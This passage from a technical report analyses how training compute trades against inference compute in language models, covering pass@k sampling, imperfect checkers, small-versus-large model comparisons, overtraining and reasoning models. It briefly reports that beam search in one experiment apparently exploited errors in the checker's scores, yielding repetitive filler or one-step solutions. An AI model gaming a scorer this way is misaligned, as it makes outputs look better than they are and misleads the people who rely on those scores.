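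With unlimited submissions, the fit traded 2 orders of magnitude (OOM) of training compute for about 3 to 4 OOM of inference compute at small scales, and 4 OOM for 6 near perfect accuracy. The summary gives a maximum of 3 OOM for 6. On these figures, a checker that takes little compute lets the trade continue over a wider range, because sampling keeps helping when the system can test every attempt. It doesn't improve the exchange rate, which stays between 1.5 and 2 OOM of inference per OOM of training.

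The larger figure is much less certain. Villalobos and Atkinson warn that they extrapolated over twice the range of their data. They also tested the formula on Minerva, a Google language model for mathematics, and found that its pass@k eventually levelled off, as n@k does. If AlphaCode's pass@k would also level off with enough samples, their formula for unlimited submissions is wrong and the span is shorter.

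Later evidence on this is mixed. In experiments by Brown and colleagues, Llama 3 8B's score on MATH rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000, so its curve levelled off only near the top of the scale. But none of the eight Pythia models, the largest of which has 12 billion parameters, solved any of 140 problems from CodeContests, the AlphaCode team's benchmark, with 10,000 attempts at each. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia had seen too little code in training. A user can't trade inference for training when p is so small that 1.4 million attempts produce no success.

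The two largest studies also differ on how better training changes the curve of solve rate against attempts. Brown and colleagues found that models from one family trace S-curves of the same shape, with the better model's curve shifted toward fewer attempts. A weaker model then needs a fixed multiple of the stronger one's attempts, whatever the target solve rate. Li and colleagues found that larger models have steeper curves, so the multiple grows with the target. Suppose two models both solve 10% of problems with ten attempts, and each further tenfold increase adds 6 percentage points for the larger model and 4 for the smaller. The smaller model then needs 10 times as many attempts as the larger to reach 22%, and 100 times as many to reach 34%.

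These findings may be compatible. The lower part of an S-curve gets steeper as it rises, and AlphaCode solved only about a third of its problems, so the slope would also look steeper for a model further along the same curve. But only the first pattern has a single exchange rate between training and inference compute.

### When the checker accepts wrong answers

All the pass@k figures assume that the checker is right. A small rate of error can change the result completely, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that the checker accepts every correct answer and also 1% of the wrong ones. If p = 1%, then 10,000 attempts contain 100 correct answers and 9,900 wrong ones, of which 99 pass. Half of the accepted answers are wrong. If p = 0.01%, the same number of attempts contains one correct answer and about 100 wrong ones that pass, so 99% of the accepted answers are wrong. Doubling the number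 of attempts doubles both counts and leaves the proportion unchanged:

share of accepted answers that are right = p / (p + f × (1 − p))

Here f is the chance that a wrong answer passes. Extra attempts make it more likely that some answer passes, but an answer that passes is no more likely to be right. A weaker model therefore needs a more accurate checker to reach the same reliability. When p = 0.01%, f would have to be about one in a million for 99% of accepted answers to be right.

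*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this ceiling on two sets of short Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. Both have a standard set of tests and a much larger extended set. The paper used the standard tests as the checker and the extended tests to judge whether a program was actually correct. One exercise asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers from a list. A program that also turned decimals into whole numbers passed the standard tests, which contained only whole numbers, but failed the extended ones.

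Weaker models produced more of these false passes, and the relationship was nearly linear across several model families. Some of the weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited sampling, because GPT-4o's first answer was right more often than their accepted answers. Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the exercises less well and so write more fragile programs. The formula above predicts part of the pattern, since a lower p reduces the share of accepted answers that are right even if f is the same for every model.

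They also asked how many attempts a user should make if a wrong answer does harm. They scored each correct accepted program as 1 and subtracted a penalty of between 0 and 8 for each false pass. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even when computation carried no penalty. With a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts. Later attempts go mostly to hard exercises, because the model solves the easy ones within a few attempts, and a program that passes on a hard exercise is more likely to be wrong. False passes rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B, but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, which could therefore make many more attempts when the penalty was low. The researchers could not explain the difference.

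Arithmetic implies a ceiling for any checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers, but the ceiling's height depends on the tests. In this experiment the effect came mainly from exercises with poor tests, and better tests can raise the ceiling a long way. When Li and colleagues generated additional tests for CodeContests, 4% of accepted programs were wrong, compared with 30% to 60% in earlier collections. However, Stroebl and colleagues used tests written by people, which most real tasks lack. Tests written by a language model might be worse, and might also reject correct programs.

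Rejecting correct programs is a less serious fault, because a user can usually overcome it with more attempts. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 35 of 122 CodeContests problems rejected at least one solution that the data set lists as correct, often because a problem allowed several valid outputs and the tests accepted only one.

Stroebl and colleagues did not test methods that compare the accepted answers with each other. AlphaCode does this by grouping answers, and Cobbe and colleagues improved their results by taking a vote among the solutions their checker ranked highest. Such methods can help when wrong answers fail in different ways, because no single error is then repeated often, but not when most of the accepted answers contain the same mistake.

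A trained checker can also make the system return a wrong answer by scoring it above the correct ones. In the GSM8K experiment, accuracy rose until the system sampled 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the checker rates very highly. A larger checker may help, but the evidence conflicts. Cobbe and colleagues found that a large generator with a small checker did much better than the reverse. In *TinyGSM*, however, a generator of 125 million parameters with a checker of 1.3 billion scored 74.1% on another set of arithmetic problems, slightly above the 72.2% for the opposite arrangement. If the checker is a large model, the training-compute requirement should also include the compute used to train it.

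Without a good checker, most of the benefit of many attempts disappears. On the MATH problems where Llama 3 8B's pass@k rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, Brown and colleagues also tried choosing one answer by majority vote or with a trained scoring model. The best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. A majority vote can't select an answer that appears in 1% of the attempts if some wrong answer appears more often. Proof assistants, by contrast, accept no false proofs, so the ceiling doesn't apply to them as long as the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. This makes them especially useful for unsolved problems.

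### How training changes the value of more attempts

Recent theory tries to explain how training and repeated attempts interact. Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, studies a model simple enough to solve exactly. It learns to predict a number from a fixed set of features, and some cases are inherently more erratic than others. An attempt succeeds if it lands within a small distance of the target, and the checker is perfect. After many attempts, the unsolved share follows a power law:

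unsolved share ≈ A × k^(−b)

The exponent b determines how quickly results improve with repeated attempts. Levi finds that b is the smaller of two quantities. The task fixes the first, which reflects how many cases are inherently very hard. The second reflects cases that are hard only because the model has not learned enough, and it grows as training reduces the model's average error. More training therefore raises b until it reaches the task's limit, after which training still lowers A but no longer changes b.

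If b changes with training, the exchange rate can't be constant. The next table shows how many attempts two hypothetical models need when A is 1 and further training has raised b from 0.25 to 0.5.

| Target: share unsolved | Attempts with less training (b = 0.25) | Attempts with more training (b = 0.5) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 1% | 100 million | 10,000 | 10,000 |

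The same additional training is worth 4 times as many attempts for a modest target and 10,000 times as many for a demanding one. Once b reaches its limit, the ratio is the same for every target. If training then halves A while b stays at 0.5, the model needs a quarter of the attempts whether the target is 10% or 1%. AlphaCode's steeper curves look like the stage before b reaches its limit, and the parallel curves in *Large Language Monkeys* look like the stage after, but this is a guess because Levi tested the theory on other data.

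In one of those tests, a large language model wrote solutions to GSM8K problems, and a small one learned from between 10 and 6,309 of them. As the number of examples grew, the small model's exponent rose and then levelled off, as the theory predicts. A test on images with disputed labels showed the same pattern. Levi concludes that a budget should favour training while the exponent is still rising, and more attempts once it levels off. However, the theory covers only a simple linear model with a fixed limit. Levi acknowledges that a stronger language model might make the hard cases easier, which would move the limit.

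Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, analyse a similar model without assuming a perfect checker. Their system also predicts a number, drawing k guesses that a judge scores by how close each is to its own estimate of the answer. If that estimate is near the truth, more guesses always reduce the error. If it is far off, there is a best number of guesses, beyond which the judge's scores keep improving but the answers become less accurate. Their experiments with Llama 3 8B on GSM8K showed the same behaviour when a general-purpose language model acted as the judge. When they used a model specialised in checking mathematical steps, the error kept falling almost steadily with more attempts.

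With a perfect judge that always picks the best guess, the squared error falls as 1/k², because the nearest of k random guesses is roughly 1/k away from the correct answer. Doubling the number of guesses therefore cuts the error to a quarter. If the system already has plenty of training data, doubling the data hardly reduces the error, so repeated sampling is clearly the better use of compute. Halder and Pehlevan show that this advantage shrinks as the task gets noisier (their measure of difficulty), and that in other settings more data helps more than extra guesses.

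The effect of extra training compute also depends on the kind of training. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned their 6-billion-parameter model on the same 7,500 problems for up to 100 passes, its success with one attempt kept improving. But its success with 100 attempts peaked within the first few passes and then fell sharply, because the model became overconfident and its attempts covered fewer different approaches. They therefore stopped after two passes when they needed a model to generate many attempts.

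## Small and large language models compared at equal total compute

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model that answers each question once, or a smaller one that makes many attempts at each question. A fair comparison adds training and inference compute together, which requires an estimate of how much people will use the model.

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran this comparison on the MATH benchmark with PaLM 2-S*, a Google language model. They chose mathematics because they expected extra inference compute to help most when a model already has the knowledge it needs and the hard part is reasoning from it.

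### Search and revision

Snell and colleagues used the extra inference compute in two ways, one of which was search. For the search, they trained a checker that scores every step of a solution. To produce the checker's training data without human labels, they had the model continue the solution many times from each step and recorded how often it reached the right answer.

The simplest search samples N complete solutions, adds up the scores of those that share a final answer, and returns the answer with the highest total. Beam search applies the checker after each step. With a budget of 64 and a beam width of 4, it samples 64 first steps, keeps the best 16, samples four continuations of each, and repeats until the solutions are complete.

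Beam search did much better than plain sampling at small budgets but often did worse at large ones. On easy questions, its accuracy dropped as the budget grew. Some of its solutions ended in repetitive filler and others shrank to one or two steps, probably because the search was exploiting errors in the checker's scores. On moderately hard questions, which the model rarely answers correctly on its own, beam search was consistently better.

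For revision, the model sees its earlier answers and tries to improve on them. Existing models do this badly when merely asked to, so Snell and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. They favoured wrong answers that resembled the right one, so that the model would learn to edit its work rather than start again. The fine-tuned model kept improving beyond four revisions, but it also turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones. The system therefore picks an answer from the whole chain, using the checker or a majority vote. Easy questions gained most from a single long chain of revisions, and hard ones from several chains in parallel.

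The researchers sampled 2,048 answers to each question, sorted the questions into five equal groups by success rate, and used the best method for each group. This matched or nearly matched plain sampling with as little as a quarter of the compute. That figure excludes the 2,048 samples per question used to estimate difficulty, eight times the largest search budget of 256.

### One model against another 14 times larger

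The main comparison sets the small model, with search or revision, against a model with about 14 times as many parameters that answers once. Both train on the same amount of data. If the larger model has M times the parameters, both its training and its inference take M times the compute. The small model saves most of that training compute, and its users can apply the saving to inference. For equal totals, they can multiply its inference by

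M + 3 × (M − 1) / R

where R is the number of tokens the model generates over its lifetime divided by the number it trained on. Snell and colleagues tested three values of R. The other columns below follow from the formula with M = 14.

| R | Large model's inference compute, relative to its training | Small-model answers per large-model answer | Exchange rate at which the models tie |
|---|---|---|---|
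| 0.16 | 0.05 | 258 | 1.1 |
| 0.79 | 0.26 | 63 | 0.57 |
| 22 | 7.3 | 16 | 0.05 |

The last column is the exchange rate the small model needs to match the large one. At R = 0.16, the small model can generate 258 answers, each with a fourteenth of the large model's compute, so it uses about 18 times as much inference. That is 1.27 OOM more inference in return for 1.15 OOM less training. At R = 22, it has almost no additional compute per question and has to match the large model with only 16 answers. The exchange rate in the GSM8K experiment of Cobbe and colleagues, where 0.9 OOM of inference replaced 1.4 OOM of training, would be good enough at the lowest R but would narrowly fall short at the middle one.

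On easy and intermediate questions, the small model generally won at the two lower ratios. The large model was usually better on hard questions and at the highest ratio, although the small model could keep its lead at that ratio on the easiest questions. No method made much progress on the hardest fifth of questions with any budget, because the small model almost never produces a right answer for a search to find. Snell and colleagues conclude that training and inference compute are not exchangeable one for one.

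Parts of the experiment's design favour the small model. The large model made only one attempt, though its users could also have sampled several answers and trained a checker. Its developers had also increased its parameters without adding data, which is not the best use of 14 times the training compute. The method for each difficulty group was chosen with knowledge of the right answers. The experiment shows that a small model with search can beat a much larger one without it, but not that the small model is the best choice for the total budget.

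### What the FLOP counts leave out

In *Inference Scaling Laws*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked which model size performs best for a given amount of inference compute per question, without counting training compute. They fine-tuned Pythia models of several sizes, sampled answers to GSM8K questions from each, and chose the final answers by voting, with each vote weighted by a checker's score. Small models did best at low budgets, but their performance levelled off and larger models overtook them as budgets grew. They also prove that accuracy under such voting converges exponentially fast to a limit that depends only on the model and the checker.

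Their fit for the best number of parameters N at an inference budget of C FLOP is:

log₁₀ C = 1.19 × log₁₀ N + 2.03

By this formula, if the budget grows tenfold, the model should be about seven times larger, which leaves only about 1.4 times as many tokens per question. Most of the additional inference compute therefore goes into running a bigger model, which also takes more compute to train.

In a second set of experiments, Wu and colleagues compared two sizes of Llemma, an open model for mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter model used about half as much inference compute to match the 34-billion-parameter model. They also designed a tree search that generates more continuations from promising partial solutions. The smaller model scored 46.8% on MATH problems with this search, using 1.48e14 FLOP per question, while the larger model scored 46.7% with ordinary voting, using 1.21e15 FLOP. With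 the tree search, the larger model scored 49.2%.

These totals appear to leave out the checker's compute, since the FLOP per sampled solution is proportional to the size of the model that wrote it. The checker had 34 billion parameters in every experiment. If it processes each solution once, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, the eightfold saving from tree search would fall to just under threefold. Instead of the twofold saving at equal accuracy, the small model would use about 1.5 times as much compute as the large one.

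*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on 500 MATH problems. The large model wrote a single chain of reasoning for each problem, while the small one used search and a checker model. The checkers in the study had between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. The results also depended heavily on the choice of checker. With some checkers, search did worse than a majority vote because those checkers had learned to score the solutions of other models.

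FLOP are also an imperfect measure of the resources needed to run a model. To generate each token, a processor has to fetch the model's weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. *Kinetics* (2025) criticises both Snell's and Wu's groups for largely overlooking this bottleneck.

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) estimates running time from both arithmetic and memory transfer. It compares Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and finds that the large model without additional inference can be more efficient than the small one with a lot of it. Many of these questions, unlike those in MATH, test knowledge, which a model can't acquire by sampling more answers. This may explain the result as much as memory transfer does.

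Wunderlich and colleagues also found the largest gains on hard questions. With 15 to 20 times the compute of a single answer, the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 8.4% to 17.4% on hard questions but only from 94.4% to 96.6% on easy ones. This seems to contradict the MATH results, but Wunderlich's hard group includes every question the model answers correctly less than 25% of the time. Snell and colleagues would have put many of those in their middle groups, where search also helped.

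Results for models that read images also depend on the task. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that small models gained most from additional inference and could outperform larger ones, but that additional inference often reduced accuracy on questions that mainly require recognizing what is in the picture.

### Training a model for repeated sampling

All of these experiments started from finished models. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, asked how developers should train a model if they know that its users will sample it repeatedly. They began with the formula that Chinchilla's developers fitted to the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

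loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to data. Roberts and colleagues redefined the loss as the negative logarithm of pass@k, averaged over the questions in a task, and added a term G / k^γ that shrinks as the number of attempts k grows. They then set one cap on training compute (6ND) and another on inference (2Nk). If the developer uses both budgets in full, the formula becomes:

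loss = E + A / N^α + B × (6N / training cap)^β + G × (2N / inference cap)^γ

A larger model reduces the A term but increases the other two, because the same total compute covers less training data and fewer attempts. The original Chinchilla calculation includes only the penalty for less data. Adding the penalty for fewer attempts makes the best model size smaller.

The researchers fitted this formula to 106 models with between 5 million and 901 million parameters. They also fitted a second version that predicts pass@k directly and allows for questions of different difficulty. Both versions predicted that the best models would be much smaller, and trained on far more data, than Chinchilla's rule of about 20 tokens per parameter implies. To check this, the researchers trained 21 overtrained models and compared the best of them with the best Chinchilla-style ones, using 2.56e19 FLOP for training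 and 2e9 FLOP per token for inference.

| Task | Stage | Best overtrained model | Best Chinchilla-style model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | Before fine-tuning | 49.9% (37M parameters) | 27.3% (455M) |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | Before fine-tuning | 1.4% (37M) | 0.3% (901M) |
| SciQ (science exams) | Before fine-tuning | 1.2% (37M) | 0.22% (611M) |
| OpenBookQA | After fine-tuning | 2.6% (37M) | 0.38% (901M) |
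| SciQ | After fine-tuning | 66.8% (84M) | 57.6% (347M) |

The overtrained models scored higher on all eight tasks. Within the training budget, a model with 37 million parameters can be trained on about 115 billion tokens, or about 3,100 per parameter. The inference budget then allows it 27 attempts, compared with two for the 455-million-parameter model and one for the 901-million-parameter model. Because the score is pass@k, a user without a reliable checker would benefit much less, and perhaps not at all.

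Roberts and colleagues ran a limited test of whether the advantage lasts through post-training, the further training that developers give a model before release. They fine-tuned their models on questions from three of the tasks, and the overtrained ones still did best. The recommended amount of overtraining fell somewhat, which fits earlier evidence that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune. The test did not include the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models.

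Scale is a bigger source of uncertainty, because the published recommendations extend to training runs of 1e25 FLOP, more than five orders of magnitude beyond the largest run in the study. The two fits predicted the overtrained models' results with average errors of 2.8% and 8.4%, and both were somewhat too optimistic.

### The best split between training and inference

Roberts and colleagues treat the two budgets as given. A developer who can move compute between them also needs to know how much to spend on each. Let T be training compute and I the inference compute per task, and suppose that more training reduces I along a fixed power law:

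I = c × T^(−a)

The exponent a is the exchange rate, since 1 OOM of extra training saves a OOM of inference, and c is a constant that reflects how hard the task is. If people use the model on n tasks, the total is:

total = T + n × c × T^(−a)

At the minimum, a small change in T leaves the total unchanged, so the slope is zero:

1 − a × n × c × T^(−a−1) = 0

Multiplying by T gives T = a × n × I. Increasing training by 1% adds 0.01 × T to total compute and saves about 0.01 × a × n × I of inference, so the developer should keep adding training until the two amounts are equal.

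Training then takes a share a / (1 + a) of all compute, which is half when a is 1, 55% at the Hex rate of 1.2, and two-thirds when a is 2. The optimal amount of training compute grows with the number of tasks, n, in proportion to n^(1/(1+a)). When a is 1, the optimum for 100 times as many tasks uses 10 times as much training compute and a tenth as much inference compute per task. A forecaster estimating the training compute needed to reach a capability with the least total compute therefore has to specify how many tasks the model will perform.

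The rule also explains much of the effect of R in the MATH experiment. At R = 22, the large model's inference takes about seven times as much compute as its training, so for exchange rates near 1 the developer should train more. At R = 0.16, training takes 19 times as much compute as inference, so a smaller model is the better choice except on the hardest questions, where inference can't replace training at all.

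Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* derives the same split and argues that AI companies should use roughly equal amounts of compute on the two. In its example, a company uses 1 zettaFLOP (1e21 FLOP) on training and 100 on inference. If the exchange rate is 1, the company can use 10 on each instead, which cuts the total from 101 zettaFLOP to 20 with no loss of performance. The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact rate, because the best split would be as uneven as ten to one only if the rate were below 0.1 or above 10, and most measured rates are much closer to 1.

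Epoch AI compares this with a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Models at the time were trained on around 10 trillion tokens, and each training token takes three times the compute of a generated one, so training a model and generating a year's tokens took similar amounts of compute. This is weak evidence, because the estimate treats all of OpenAI's tokens as if they came from a single model.

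The argument fails at the limits of the range over which training compute can be traded for inference compute. In the invented example from the start of this report, the exchange rate was 2, and inference per task fell from 1e18 to 1e14 FLOP as training rose from 1e23 to 1e25 FLOP. For 100 million tasks, the best training run is about 1.3e24 FLOP, and total inference takes half as much. For 10 trillion tasks, the formula gives 5.8e25 FLOP of training, but training beyond 1e25 no longer saves any inference. The developer therefore stops at 1e25, and inference takes a hundred times as much compute as training. For 100 tasks, the developer can't go below 1e23, and inference takes only a thousandth as much compute as training.

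In this example the rule holds for between 50,000 and 50 billion tasks. That range of 6 OOM is the sum of the spans in training (2 OOM) and inference (4 OOM). The spans add in this way for any trade with a constant exchange rate, because n = T / (a × I). As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson say each technique trades about 1 OOM of one kind of compute for somewhat more than 1 OOM of the other. A single technique would then keep training and total inference compute roughly equal over only a little more than a hundredfold range of use. Combining techniques widens the range, but usage could easily differ by more than that between popular models and specialised research systems.

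Epoch AI says that the known trades may "run out of steam", and considers this the most plausible way for its conclusion to be wrong. It also assumes that companies can predict demand before training, and counts FLOP without allowing for memory limits or falling hardware prices.

### Overtraining: more training to save inference

A developer who expects heavy use can make the opposite trade, training a small model for longer so that each answer takes less compute. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) calculates the parameter count and amount of training data that reach a given loss with the least training and inference compute combined.

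If users will process 2 trillion tokens, replacing a Chinchilla-style model of 13 billion parameters with an equally good one of 7 billion reduces total training and inference compute by 17%. If they will process 10 trillion tokens and need the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much data, which reduces the total by 28%.

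In the larger example, training compute rises by 29% and inference compute falls by 55%. This saves about 3 OOM of inference compute per OOM of added training compute, a much better rate than those for search. The rate is high because Chinchilla's proportions minimize training compute for a given loss, and a small departure from a minimum adds very little. The rate gets worse as the model shrinks further. Over the full span that Villalobos and Atkinson estimated, adding 1.2 OOM of training compute saves 0.7 OOM of inference compute.

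The calculation holds only if a small model's loss keeps falling as it trains on far more data than usual. Sardana and colleagues tested this by training 47 models with between 150 million and 6 billion parameters. The smallest kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the larger ones, tested only up to 1,000, showed no plateau. The models improved more slowly than formulas fitted to ordinary training runs predict, so those formulas overstate how much a developer can shrink the model.

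The case for overtraining is stronger when compute is measured in dollars instead of FLOP. Processors typically reach 40% to 60% of their peak speed in training but can fall to about 1% when they generate text, so a FLOP of inference can be much more expensive than a FLOP of training. For a model of Chinchilla's size and 2 trillion tokens of inference, Sardana and colleagues find that the Chinchilla-style design uses 1.3% more FLOP than the design with the lowest total FLOP, but costs 36% more than the cheapest design.

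Meta's Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 7.2e23 FLOP by the 6ND rule. Chinchilla has almost nine times as many parameters but took less training compute, 5.9e23 FLOP. Developers use extra training compute on a model like Llama 3 8B so that it needs less compute to run. Its training total can therefore overstate the minimum training compute needed to reach the same capability.

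## Reasoning models: how many tokens replace a larger training run

In the experiments described so far, a separate program supplied the extra inference compute by sampling many answers or running a search. A reasoning model does much of this work within a single response. Its developers train it to write a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. Nearly every leading language model now works this way, and many let users choose how much reasoning to pay for. To estimate the training compute that a capability requires, a forecaster now needs to know how much training compute a given number of reasoning tokens can replace.

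### How training makes longer answers useful

A language model uses about the same compute on each token, however hard the question is. If it has to answer at once, it can use little more than one token's worth of compute. When it writes out its steps, it reads the earlier ones before producing each new token, so a longer answer allows more computation.

*Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) tests this on GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model whose users can switch reasoning off. The researchers gave it three kinds of problem, including one about whether a network contains a route between two points. Without reasoning, accuracy soon fell to chance as the problems grew. Accuracy was nearly perfect with any level of reasoning, and the number of tokens grew roughly in proportion to problem size.

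A model has to learn to use the extra length. Developers teach this in a second stage of training, after the model has learned to predict text in pretraining. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* explains that the model receives feedback on its solutions to difficult problems through reinforcement learning, which makes successful behaviour more likely. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, the first prominent model of this kind, in September 2024. OpenAI reported that o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the current one failed.

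OpenAI's results on the 2024 AIME, a math competition for strong American high-school students, show how much reasoning training increased the value of inference compute. GPT-4o, an earlier model, solved 9.3% of the problems with one answer per problem and 13.4% with a majority vote among 64 answers. o1 solved 74.4% with a single long answer per problem.

OpenAI also published two charts of o1's AIME accuracy against compute on a logarithmic scale. Accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning in one chart and with more thinking time in the other. The charts don't show how much thinking time would replace a given amount of training, because each varies only one kind of compute and the training chart covers reinforcement learning without pretraining. A commenter on *o1 a technical primer*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wrote that the two horizontal axes probably cover very different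 amounts of compute, since a company can spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training but could hardly spend that much on each answer.

### Epoch AI's estimate of a tenfold gain

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* expresses the improvement in units of training compute. The researchers fitted an S-curve that relates pretraining compute to benchmark scores within one company's series of models. They then found the point where this curve reaches the reasoning model's score:

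compute-equivalent gain = training compute at that point / training compute of the ordinary model

The gain for o1 and GPT-4o is about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI also applied the method to the hardest MATH problems and a mock AIME, and to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The results for Claude ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to these models' training compute.

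The gain also depends on much longer answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and switching on its "extended thinking" multiplied that by another 10 to 20. In total, 1.3 to 1.8 OOM more tokens accompanied a gain worth about 1 OOM of training compute. Epoch AI attributes roughly half of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to reasoning training and half to extended thinking. If so, extended thinking used 1 to 1.3 OOM more tokens to replace about 0.5 OOM of training compute, or about 2 to 2.6 OOM of tokens per OOM of training compute.

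The philosopher Toby Ord attributes more of the improvement to length. In *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference*, he separates the gain at an unchanged length from the gain due to longer chains:

| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Further gain from longer chains |
|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points |

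On MATH, the longer chains were up to 30 times the original length. Ord measures gains in percentage points and Epoch AI measures them in equivalent training compute, so their splits may differ. Neither split fully separates the effect of reasoning training from the effect of longer chains, because the training also makes long chains productive.

The tenfold figure depends heavily on the curve used to relate training compute to accuracy. Denain found in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* that, across many companies' models, ten times more training compute goes with about 12 more points on GPQA Diamond. In Epoch AI's tests, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. At Denain's rate, that 29-point difference corresponds to 2.4 orders of magnitude, or about 260 times the training compute, instead of 9 times. The curve for OpenAI's own models is presumably much steeper, perhaps because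 its later models also had better algorithms. Epoch AI acknowledges that ignoring such improvements could make its estimate too low.

Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had scores from both reasoning and non-reasoning models. Gains were weak on GeoBench, where the model guesses where a photograph was taken, and on a test of creative fiction. Epoch AI suspects that developers find it easier to train reasoning where a program can check the answer, but says it can't reliably predict which tasks will benefit. Because benchmarks tend to have checkable answers, the 10% may understate how often reasoning fails to help in ordinary work.

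Gains from reasoning are also uneven among newer models. *ActuBench* (2026) compares six models with and without reasoning on actuarial questions. Reasoning added about 3.5 points on average for 2.5 times the inference cost. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 13 points for 4.7 times the cost, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 2 points.

### One order of magnitude of training against 14 times the tokens

These estimates convert a gain in score into training compute. A more direct method is to find models that reach the same score with different amounts of training and compare how many tokens they use. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), prompted by a proposed treaty that would cap training runs, does this with public data. It matches scores and token counts from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, to Epoch AI's estimates of training compute.

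He divided the runs on each of four benchmarks into eight bands by token count and plotted the average of the ten highest scores in each band. To separate the effect of training, he repeated this within bands of training compute half an order of magnitude wide, from 1e22 to 1e27 FLOP. Models with more training compute generally scored higher at any number of tokens. He also split the runs by half-year of release. Newer models scored higher for the same number of tokens, and the best run generally used more tokens in later periods. In every period, the curves eventually flattened.

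Those plateaus don't show that a given model stops improving. The highest token band contains the models that write the most, and if few of them are strong, the curve flattens even if each would do better with more reasoning.

Tests of single models are better evidence, and they sometimes show plateaus. In Epoch AI's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 66% on GPQA Diamond without extended thinking and 77% with it, whether the limit was 16,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens, although it ran 45% longer at the highest limit than at the lowest. On the hardest MATH problems, it scored 68% without extended thinking and 86%, 90% and 91% at the same three limits.

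Accuracy can also plateau because the model stops writing before it reaches the token limit. In one experiment from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens corrected none of 1,319 answers, but the model used only 2.9 more tokens on average. *Concise-9B* (2026) suggests that larger limits help mainly by letting long reasoning chains finish. In 387 cases where a 9-billion-parameter model solved a problem in one attempt and failed in another, the shorter attempt was correct 60% of the time.

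Ruiloba Portilla's main result is that saving one order of magnitude (OOM) of training compute takes about 1.4 OOM more inference compute. This estimate compares how many tokens two training-compute bands need to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond. The lower band needs 1.6 million tokens and the higher band needs 111,300, a ratio of 14.4, or 1.16 OOM. Rounding can't explain the difference from 1.4 OOM, which would require about 2.8 million tokens in the lower band.

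The gap in FLOP is smaller still, because the smaller model uses less compute per token. If the larger model has √10 (about 3.2) times as many parameters, the smaller one needs only about 4.5 times as much inference compute, a gap of 0.66 OOM. This correction would be smaller if the larger model's extra training compute went mostly into data. For example, OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b differ about ninefold in training compute, but the larger one has only 1.4 times as many active parameters.

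| How to measure the gap | Extra inference for 1 OOM less training |
|---|---|
| Tokens, as Ruiloba Portilla states it | 1.4 OOM |
| Tokens, recalculated from his counts | 1.16 OOM |
| FLOP, if active parameters differ as in the gpt-oss pair | 1.0 OOM |
| FLOP, if active parameters differ by √10 | 0.66 OOM |

The width of the training bands adds further uncertainty. If one band starts at 1e24 FLOP and the other at 1e25, models in them can differ in training compute by 0.5 to 1.5 orders of magnitude. Based on the token count alone, the exchange rate could then be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.3.

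The token counts are also totals for a whole benchmark run. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the higher band's 111,300 tokens are at most about 560 per question, compared with about 8,100 in the lower band. The models that reach 70% in the higher band therefore probably reason very little. If so, the comparison is largely between big models that answer directly and smaller ones with reasoning training, and it can't isolate the effect of additional tokens.

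For very long chains, the 2N rule gives too low a figure because it leaves out attention, the work of relating each token to the earlier ones. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, include it in their formula:

FLOP per token ≈ 2 × N + 2 × L × d × n

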